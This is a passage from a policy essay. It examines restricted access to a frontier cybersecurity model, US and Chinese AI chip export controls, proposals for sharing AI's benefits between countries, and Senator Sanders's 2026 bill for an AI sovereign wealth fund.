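Anthropic largely accepts this argument. It wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and an organisation that gets access near the end would have little time to use the model before attackers have a similar one.

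Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe can't claim to control its own affairs if Washington decides which models it may access. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could let someone use knowledge of software flaws as a weapon. This worry is reasonable even if every participant behaves well, because participating companies may have known for some weeks about flaws in software that European banks used every day, without the banks knowing.

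Neither case supports giving the model to everybody. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to the public in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the hospital with the ten-year-old booking system, and they would have acted faster. The better policy is to check and admit many more defenders quickly, starting with the suppliers of widely used software. Anthropic has moved in that direction, but it took six months to open the expanded programme, a large part of the defenders' head start of perhaps a year.

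### Did any law require Anthropic to share?

US law apparently does not require Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos Preview more widely. CMS concluded in April that the law left it to the company to decide whether to release a model broadly. California's SB 53 does not give anyone a right to use a model. Civil rights law would stop Anthropic from refusing a customer because of race, but not from refusing one for being small or little known.

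Competition law is unlikely to help most organisations without access to Mythos. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a dominant company can usually choose whom it deals with. The exceptions are narrow, and the best known involved a ski company that ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. A hospital would have almost no chance because it isn't Anthropic's rival. A small security company might have a slightly better chance if its product competes with Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. It could argue that Anthropic was using its control of Mythos to favour its own product.

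EU law is a little more open to such claims. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment (1998), a dominant company may have to supply a competitor if its product is indispensable and the refusal would eliminate competition and has no objective justification. Mythos is hard to call indispensable because OpenAI has rival models. The danger of misuse would also be a strong justification for refusing, at least until Anthropic had admitted companies that were no safer than the one it refused. An agreement between Anthropic and the launch partners to keep out a competitor would be much easier to challenge, but Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself.

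Public-utility law comes closest to what the excluded organisations wanted. Railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers must often serve customers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination. Neither the United States nor the EU treats AI developers this way, and a duty to serve everyone who can pay would defeat the purpose of a restricted release. A legislature could instead require a developer to give access on equal terms to every defender who meets published security conditions. That would keep the safety check and remove most of the favouritism.

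Regulators have some rights of access, such as the AI Office's power to test frontier models, enforceable since August 2026. In April, CMS doubted whether the EU AI Act applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model enters the EU market. ENISA got access a month after the new powers began, which suggests that they helped, but the Commission has not said whether they did. In any case, a power to evaluate a model serves a different purpose from Project Glasswing. It lets officials judge how dangerous the model is, but does not give a Greek bank any right to use the model to check its own software.

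### What fair criteria would look like

Anthropic justified its choices in June on the grounds that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. This is a sensible, non-arbitrary basis for deciding who goes first. But counting the people affected favours large countries. A failure of the payment system in a country of five million people could never affect the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most partners, yet it would stop almost everyone in that country from buying food. It would be fairer to also consider what share of a population depends on a system and whether those people have an alternative.

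Money matters too. After the credits run out, Mythos Preview costs participants $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. An organisation whose scan used two billion tokens of input and 100 million of output would pay

2,000 × $25 + 100 × $125 = $62,500

before paying anyone to repair what the model found. JPMorganChase would hardly notice the expense, but a rural hospital might have to choose between the scan and a nurse. Credits should therefore go mainly to organisations that can't pay, and a large technology company doesn't need them.

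Procedure was the weakest part of the programme. For six months, most organisations had no general way to apply. Anthropic named few of the members, and in June it decided which members could keep the Preview but didn't publish its criteria. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a public list of members would help attackers choose targets. But a company can keep its members secret and still publish its criteria, tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, or let someone else review its decisions.

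Anthropic has asked the government for much the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and says the state should block unsafe models only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The objection was justified. The order also restricted access by nationality, so it excluded a trusted foreign engineer at Anthropic but could still allow access to an untrustworthy American. But a hospital that Anthropic refuses access has as strong a claim to be given reasons as Anthropic had when the government shut its models down.

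The launch announcement suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run work like Project Glasswing. Such a body could hear appeals from rejected applicants, and it would have less reason than Anthropic to favour important customers. It would also be slower, and US officials might still overrule it.

### Having an agent, a good agent or many agents

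As people start to rely on AI agents, restricted release may affect inequality as well as security. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides this inequality into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality includes how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, which outside tools it can use, and how it tends to behave. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once.

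Project Glasswing mainly created a difference in the quality of the AI models that companies could use. In 2026 nearly any company could use some model to look for flaws, but few could use the best. Running more agents can make up for some of that difference. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperformed a single stronger one, especially when they differed from one another. Ten copies of the same agent tend to repeat each other's work, so an excluded bank would do better with a mixture of models. Formal access also helps little without skilled people, since a hospital with no security staff is hardly safer after receiving a list of 400 flaws.

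Agents may also compete directly. Drawing on work by Zhu and colleagues (2025), Sharp and colleagues expect that the party with the weaker agent could get a worse deal. Suppose a tenant would pay up to €1,200 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept €1,000. Two equally good agents might settle on €1,100. If the landlord's agent is better and wins three quarters of the €200 difference, the rent is €1,150, and the tenant pays €600 more a year. She may never notice, because the rent is still below the most she would have paid.

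A rental applicant is even worse off when a landlord can run more AI agents than she can. A large landlord could run a hundred agents that bargain with every applicant in the city and learn what each will accept, while her one agent talks to three landlords. Existing duties to disclose that a person is dealing with AI wouldn't help her much, since she already knows she is and can't do anything about it.

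Sharp and colleagues add that agents could instead reduce inequality. A cheap agent could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and fill in benefit forms for people who cannot afford a lawyer or an accountant. Governments could supply such agents, and even a mediocre one would be an improvement for someone who now has no help. In a negotiation, however, an agent's value depends on what the other side is using. A public agent for tenants would need a model about as good as the landlords', and if developers release their best models only to chosen organisations, the housing office providing the agent would have to be one of them.

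## Chip export controls and proposals to share AI's benefits between countries

Anthropic chose which organisations could use a finished model. A government can intervene earlier by deciding which countries may buy the chips that train and run such models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in early 2025 it planned to ration them for most of the world. Such controls may keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments. But the same chips run medical and translation models, so a country that can't buy them is less able to benefit from AI.

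### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which researchers can email, or models, which a thief can copy for almost nothing. A large computing cluster needs thousands of chips, which are hard to copy and fairly easy to count. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that single companies dominate several steps of production, including Nvidia in chip design and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print circuits. A government with influence over those companies can affect who trains large models almost anywhere.

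More computing power generally makes a model more capable, so limiting it should delay dangerous abilities. If leading developers triple their computing power every year, a rival with a third as much would be about a year behind, unless it used its chips more efficiently. Defenders could spend that year fixing software or preparing for engineered pathogens. The delay would be less useful if the rival skipped safety tests to catch up.

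But safety is only part of the motive. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US controls as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. Unlike stopping someone from using AI to design a pathogen, holding back a rival's economy does not protect people everywhere. Countries outside the dispute bear some of the burden of the controls, so they have good reason to ask which of these aims that burden serves.

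### What the diffusion rule let other countries buy

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the framework required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It did the same for the weights (the learned numbers in a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

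Exceptions then divided countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that were exempt from the limits, including Britain, Japan and France, and about 120 countries with capped imports. The capped group included Kenya and India, but also Switzerland, Poland and Israel. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the countries that could not buy the chips at all.

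BIS measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

990 × 16 = 15,840

That makes it possible to convert the limits into chips.

| Buyer in a capped country | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
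|---|---|---|
| One organisation, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| The whole country, under licence, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |

The rule would hardly have affected a Nairobi hospital that wanted 200 chips. A Kenyan laboratory that wanted 5,000 would have needed a licence and used up a tenth of the country's allocation. If the laboratory had bought 1,700 H100s instead, it would have needed nearly five years to complete 10^26 operations, assuming the same useful speed per chip as in the CalCompute example. A single cluster of all 50,000 chips would have needed about two months. Under the cap, a country could therefore have trained one model at the 2025 frontier, but only by giving up nearly every other use of its chips. A training run ten times larger would have taken 19 months.

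Every capped country had the same basic allocation, whatever its population. India could have imported one H100 for every 28,000 people, and Iceland one for every eight. Equal caps are a sensible way to prevent very large clusters, since a cluster is equally dangerous in a big country or a small one, but they are a nearly arbitrary way to divide the benefits of AI.

Approved data centre operators could import chips outside the national cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies from the 18 favoured countries could apply for a "universal" approval, and that their chips would not count against the host country's allocation. A Kenyan company could apply only for a "national" approval, which set a separate limit on its chips in each country. Both kinds of operator had to meet strict requirements for cybersecurity, ownership, supply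 chains and staff. Microsoft could therefore have built a large data centre in Nairobi more easily than a Kenyan rival with equally good security.

Kenyans could then have rented Microsoft's chips, though not freely for the largest models. In the rule, BIS (2025) warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the favoured group to train a model above the threshold created a substantial risk of an illegal export. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the model to its own country. Most people in capped countries could still have used AI, but they would have found it difficult to own at the largest scale.

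### Why the rule fell

In May 2025, four months after issuing the rule and two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Nvidia had complained that it would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission had also objected because the rule favoured 10 EU members over the other 17, although they all share a single market.

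Excluded countries therefore got much of what they wanted, but mainly because American companies wanted to sell to them. In July 2025, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* set out a policy of spreading American AI, standards and governance models around the world, partly to secure continued US "technological dominance". Countries that gain access for these reasons can lose it if US commercial or strategic interests change.

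### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US then partly loosened its policy towards China itself with a January 2026 rule under which BIS would consider licences for some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The computing power exported could not exceed half of what suppliers shipped to US customers, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

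Remote use had become the main gap in the controls. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at overseas subsidiaries. But they could rent time on chips that someone else owned in a country such as Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mostly closes that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what one organisation in a capped country could have bought each year without a licence under the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres. Operators that already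 provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may divert them. Organisations with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Brazilian university now needs a licence that an American company's office in São Paulo doesn't, even if the university guards its chips better. The rule uses nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness, as Anthropic did when it excluded Chinese-owned firms from Mythos Preview.

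The November rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The worldwide caps are gone, but a few middle-income countries now face restrictions specific to them, which they had no part in writing. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies from deploying a model abroad if the model contains a restricted technology. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

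China's proposed controls would ban some exports altogether, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or essential infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

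A developer in Kenya who has a copy of a Chinese model can adapt it to Swahili and keep running it regardless of relations between Kenya and China. She can do neither if she can only use the model through a website. Chinese models have spread abroad largely because they are cheap, so restricting access to them would probably affect poorer countries most. The draft treats open-source models fairly generously by simplifying their licences, but Beijing can still refuse to grant one. AsiaOne adds that in July, Chinese officials had already discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

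### Who has the chips, and do controls slow anyone down?

Dennis and colleagues note that the United States and China have far more computing power than any other country. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three quarters of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025) calls the places largely shut out of frontier development "compute deserts".

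Export controls did not cause most of this gap. Chips are expensive, and running them takes reliable electricity and skilled staff. Lifting every control would help Malaysia, which has data centres and buyers, much more than Malawi. Ownership of chips is also very unequal within rich countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that private companies hold most AI computing power, which is one reason professors leave universities for industry.

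The evidence on whether controls slow China down is mixed. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but Chinese companies are narrowing the gap through workarounds. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days, which was remarkably little for such a capable model. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first US controls, and it did arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the example shows a badly drawn limit as well as clever engineering. The figure also excludes earlier experiments, which may have needed many more chips.

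The November rule is evidence that controls move computing elsewhere, since BIS would have had little reason to regulate rented chips if Chinese companies had not been renting them. However, a company that trains its models in someone else's data centre pays the owner a margin and can lose access at short notice. Controls have probably delayed Chinese developers without stopping them, but any estimate of the delay is partly a guess because nobody can observe how those developers would have done with unlimited chips.

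### The objections from outside

Governments in the middle, such as Brazil's, have a stronger case against chip controls than China does, because few people expect them to misuse a frontier model. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind.

These countries also have little say in how AI is governed. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's review of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of them and more than a hundred other countries belonged to none. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could also coerce other countries by restricting a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offering to ease the restriction in return for political concessions.

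The security argument is still partly right despite these objections. If a Malaysian data centre rents thousands of chips to a company that the United States has barred from buying them, the control fails, even if Malaysia meant well. This risk justifies checking who uses the chips, which the remote-access rule does directly, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for every non-American buyer in Malaysia, including those with no Chinese customers.

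### Four ways to share the benefits

International benefit sharing would give excluded countries some of AI's benefits, either in return for restraint or because they need them. Dennis and colleagues divide the options into sharing the resources for developing AI (including computing power and skills), sharing access to finished models, and sharing money.

| Benefit | Who could pay | Danger it could add | Conditions that could reduce the danger |
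|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers through lower prices, or governments through subsidies | More people able to misuse a model, and no way to recall one they have downloaded | Online access with monitoring and limits on modification |
| Computing power | Governments, development banks, donors or cloud companies | Training of dangerous models, and more competitors in a race | Renting chips out instead of giving them away, with checks on large training runs |
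| Money | AI companies, or taxpayers in the countries where they are based | Little directly, though a government could steal it or spend it on risky AI | Payments straight to households, with independent audits |
| Training | Governments, universities or AI companies | Little, though some skills also help attackers | Courses on local uses, safety and cyber defence |

One way to share AI's benefits is to widen access to models. Anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot, but paid subscriptions are expensive in poor countries. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, and a year's subscription was at least 21% of average income in the poorest countries. Developers could charge less there, as many software companies do, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. Prices have also been falling without any scheme, and Dennis and colleagues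 accept that the market may make some benefit sharing redundant.

Several governments could pool computing chips, as European countries pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Existing public computing facilities are mostly in rich countries and mostly serve researchers there. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public facilities with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, partly funded by development banks. The facilities would give priority to public-interest projects under published criteria, and independent reviewers would check the decisions. This is a better procedure than Project Glasswing offered its applicants.

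Renting out chips is safer than giving them away, because a cloud provider can look for signs of an unusually large training run and cut it off. But the power to cut off access also makes the recipient dependent on the provider. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models when a US order led the company to switch them off. A health ministry that relied on a donated model would want a contract with a notice period and the right to move its work elsewhere, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends safeguards of that kind.

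One way to share AI's benefits is to give money, which recipients can spend on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax the profits and increase foreign aid, or buy shares in AI companies and send the dividends abroad. Most plans for public ownership, however, would pay the dividends to the country's own residents.

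It is hard to get anyone to pay for sharing AI's benefits between countries. A 1% levy on $500 billion of profits would raise $5 billion, or about $7 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Meaningful payments would need a much higher rate, and voters have not been generous so far. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

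Teaching people to build and adapt AI is cheap and fairly safe, but graduates may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Without local jobs or computing power, the money spent on training could end up benefiting laboratories in California.

These options depend on one another and on ordinary infrastructure. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with internet connections and narrow applications for health or farming, which do little to help an attacker. This is good advice, but it leaves out the countries that most resent chip controls, such as Singapore, which wants chips and doesn't need broadband cables.

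Benefit sharing can also affect the race between leading developers. A country that is behind may speed up if it receives advanced technology and decides it now has a chance of winning. A credible promise of money could have the opposite effect, because losing the race would do it less harm. But *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that rivalry between the United States and China strongly shapes who receives AI's benefits, and each is likely to favour countries that take its side.

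### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement in which countries accept restraint in exchange for access to technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

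Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs projects that help its members use nuclear technology. But Article IV of the treaty doesn't specify how much help anyone must give or at what price, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Dennis and colleagues use the treaty as a warning because its rules improved everyone's security but also entrenched an inequality that has become more contentious over time.

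Even so, the treaty treated other countries better than chip controls do, because they agreed to it and received legal promises in exchange. The US government wrote and dropped the diffusion rule on its own. The closest the rule came to a bargain was an offer to roughly double a country's chip allocation if its government signed an agreement on security and export controls.

The technical parallel between AI and nuclear power is weaker. A reactor's fuel normally needs further enrichment or chemical processing before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can measure uranium. A model that helps a doctor understand a virus may help an attacker without modification, and its weights fit on a few hard drives. Inspectors could count chips, but they would also need to know how the chips were being used. An AI treaty would therefore do better to promise access to models and computing power than copies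 of the most dangerous models. Dennis and colleagues describe a broadly similar 2024 proposal by O'Keefe for an alliance of countries that commit to safe development and keep high-risk models from non-members.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries got vaccines long before poor ones, even though public money had paid for much of the research. Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 partly to keep this from happening again. In *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), DNDi, a non-profit that develops medicines for neglected diseases, calls Article 9.5 one of the agreement's few binding commitments.

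Article 9.5 requires each country to have a policy on attaching access conditions to its public funding for developing pandemic products, and on publishing those conditions. The conditions should promote timely and fair access in an emergency, particularly for developing countries. They could include affordable prices, licences for manufacturers in developing countries and technology sharing, but each government chooses its own, so a country could comply with quite a weak policy.

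An AI version of the pandemic rule would be easy to write. A government that funds a computing cluster or a medical model could require the developer to offer the result cheaply to hospitals in poor countries. The developer would agree to this condition when it accepted the money, so the government wouldn't have to confiscate anything. But the rule wouldn't cover most frontier models, because private investors fund them. It would also need a safety exception that the pandemic rule doesn't, because some AI models, unlike vaccines, could be turned into weapons.

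The agreement's second exchange may be a more useful template for AI. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO to distribute. Countries could similarly report AI-assisted cyberattacks to a common body and receive early access to defensive models in return. The arrangement would not depend on charity, because it would make both sides safer.

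But governments have struggled to finish even the pandemic version. They left the details to an annex, which they were still negotiating in September 2026, more than a year after adopting the main text. The agreement can't enter into force without the annex and 60 ratifications, so Article 9.5 doesn't yet bind anyone either.

### What the United Nations has agreed

The UN's work on AI has produced institutions and promises to cooperate, but no duty to share anything. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, encouraging countries to help one another build AI skills and infrastructure. That September, members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An August 2025 resolution set up the dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

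None of these texts is a treaty, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind member states. The dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, which can't require the United States to license a chip or China to release a model. The dialogue also covers only non-military uses of AI, and both governments can answer almost any complaint about their export controls by saying that the controls concern national security.

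Dennis and colleagues, writing before the UN dialogue began, thought it could be a good place to negotiate benefit sharing because excluded countries would be represented. They also warned that UN processes are often too slow for AI. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two leading powers set up a separate dialogue between themselves and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI. These arrangements may do more for everyone's safety than a large meeting in Geneva, but they give countries such as Kenya and Brazil no say over who gets the chips.

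Funding for capacity building is also voluntary. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund of up to $3 billion for AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries. The full $3 billion would be less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries.

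## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: public ownership of AI companies

A country can share AI's gains with its own residents more easily than with the rest of the world, because it can tax the companies based within its borders. In 2026, politicians as different as President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, discussed giving Americans part of the leading AI companies. The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would put half the shares of every large AI company into a public wealth fund, pay Americans from the proceeds, and let public officials vote on how the companies behave. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

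### Half of every large AI company

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that makes network switches for data centres could owe the tax even if it has never trained a model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies the tax would cover first among the bill's practical problems.

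Companies would pay in newly issued shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has 100 shares and issues another 100 to the Treasury. The business is still worth $1 trillion, so each share is worth $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and the private owners have lost $500 billion to the fund. The company has as much cash as before to spend on research or safety.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the fund the same number. The fund would therefore keep owning half the company, including half of any new money that investors put in. Companies could avoid this by borrowing instead of selling shares, but that would make them more likely to go bankrupt, and shareholders, including the fund, are paid last in a bankruptcy. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue the companies.

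The $200 million threshold is also badly designed. A start-up with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its shares. For a start-up worth $4 billion, that extra $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. A rate that rose gradually with sales would avoid this.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. The AI company could not belong to a non-AI company or share directors with one. Google would have to part with its AI laboratory, and, read literally, the rule would also stop Microsoft from keeping its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very short compared with the roughly two years the telephone company AT&T had to carry out the break-up it agreed to in 1982.

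A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate members for five-year terms, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a representative of labour, one to a representative of public safety or national security, and others to experts in AI, privacy and managing large funds. No more than four members could belong to one party, but the president would have to choose from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held both posts, it would write all seven lists and could get around the limit by including sympathetic independents.

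The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish how it voted.

### What the $1,000 payment depends on

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right:

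5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion / 342 million people = about $1,020

However, this uses the whole annual payout, and under the bill that money is also meant to help pay for health care, education and housing. No one would have a right to a payment, either. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, so Congress would have to approve the money each year.

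For half the shares to be worth $7 trillion, the companies together must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic planned stock market listings at about $1 trillion each, according to *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax. Those two would supply only about a seventh of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chip makers and the AI divisions of large technology companies. The estimate also uses share prices from before the tax, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors may vote against profitable decisions.

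| What happens to the fund in one year | Available to pay out | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Its value halves in the middle of the year | $263 billion | $770 |
| Its value is $3.5 trillion all year | $175 billion | $510 |
| It stays at $7 trillion, but its only cash is dividends of 1% | $70 billion | $205 |
| It stays at $7 trillion, but the companies pay no dividends | Nothing | Nothing |

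Dividends are a bigger problem than share prices. Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable, according to Roll Call. Private shareholders would get the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a smaller figure, nearly $600 billion, for all AI-related investment projected in the United States in 2026. Large US companies typically pay a little over 1% of their share value in dividends each year.

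The fund could also sell shares. Roll Call describes the bill as banning sales, but the text says only that no payout may "require" one, which seems to leave the commission free to sell if it wants to. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, objects that each sale shrinks the public's stake, until there may be no revenue left. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its holding after ten years would be

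50% × 0.95^10 = about 30%

and its votes would shrink with it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares, but taxpayers would still owe the debt if the shares crashed.

Sanders's office says that if share values fell, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would still lose some of it.

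AI shares would insure workers fairly well against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that sell it should become more valuable, and the payments would rise when people most need them. If AI disappoints, the payments would shrink, but most people would keep their jobs. The Congressional Research Service raises the danger that an investment crash could cause a recession. The insurance would then fail, because people would lose payments and jobs at the same time. The commission could reduce that danger by exchanging some of its AI shares for shares in other industries. Payments could still vary widely, as they have in Alaska, where the oil-funded public wealth fund holds a broad mix of investments but paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

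### Does the public have a claim to half?

The bill's justification for the tax is that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the payments as partly corrective justice for people whose work and data the companies used, often without consent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) replies that almost everything people make, including houses and refrigerators, depends on earlier knowledge, and that writers should sue companies that used their work illegally.

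That reply is convincing on corrective justice. An equal payment gives a novelist whose books trained a model the same amount as a person who never wrote anything, and it gives a Nigerian novelist nothing. The better argument for the fund is distributive and doesn't depend on where the data came from. If AI moves a large part of national income from workers to shareholders, a country can choose to share that income more widely.

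The bill may be unlawful even if its aim is fair. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality. The most obvious ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the transfer is a taking even if it is called a tax, since otherwise the government could take half of someone's house and call that a tax. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking because New York had made a landlord accept a small cable box on a roof. If a court agreed that the transfer was a taking, the government would owe the shareholders about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

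Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case is good evidence that taxes need not be paid in cash, but it is less helpful in answering the complaint about control, because the shells gave Maryland no say in how the oyster companies ran their business. The 50% rate is not a strong reason to deny that the proposal is a tax, since the top US income tax rate reached 94% during the Second World War.

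A challenger could also argue that this is a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. To avoid this requirement, the bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax on similar grounds, treating it as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But the amount due under S. 4825 depends on how many shares a company has, not on how much AI business it does, so the tax looks more like a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax wealth without dividing the tax among the states.

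The takings objection is probably the more dangerous of the two, and its strength comes from the public's voting power. Congress could lower the risk by taking non-voting shares, but the public would then lose the votes that are supposed to make AI safer.

### Would public votes make AI safer?

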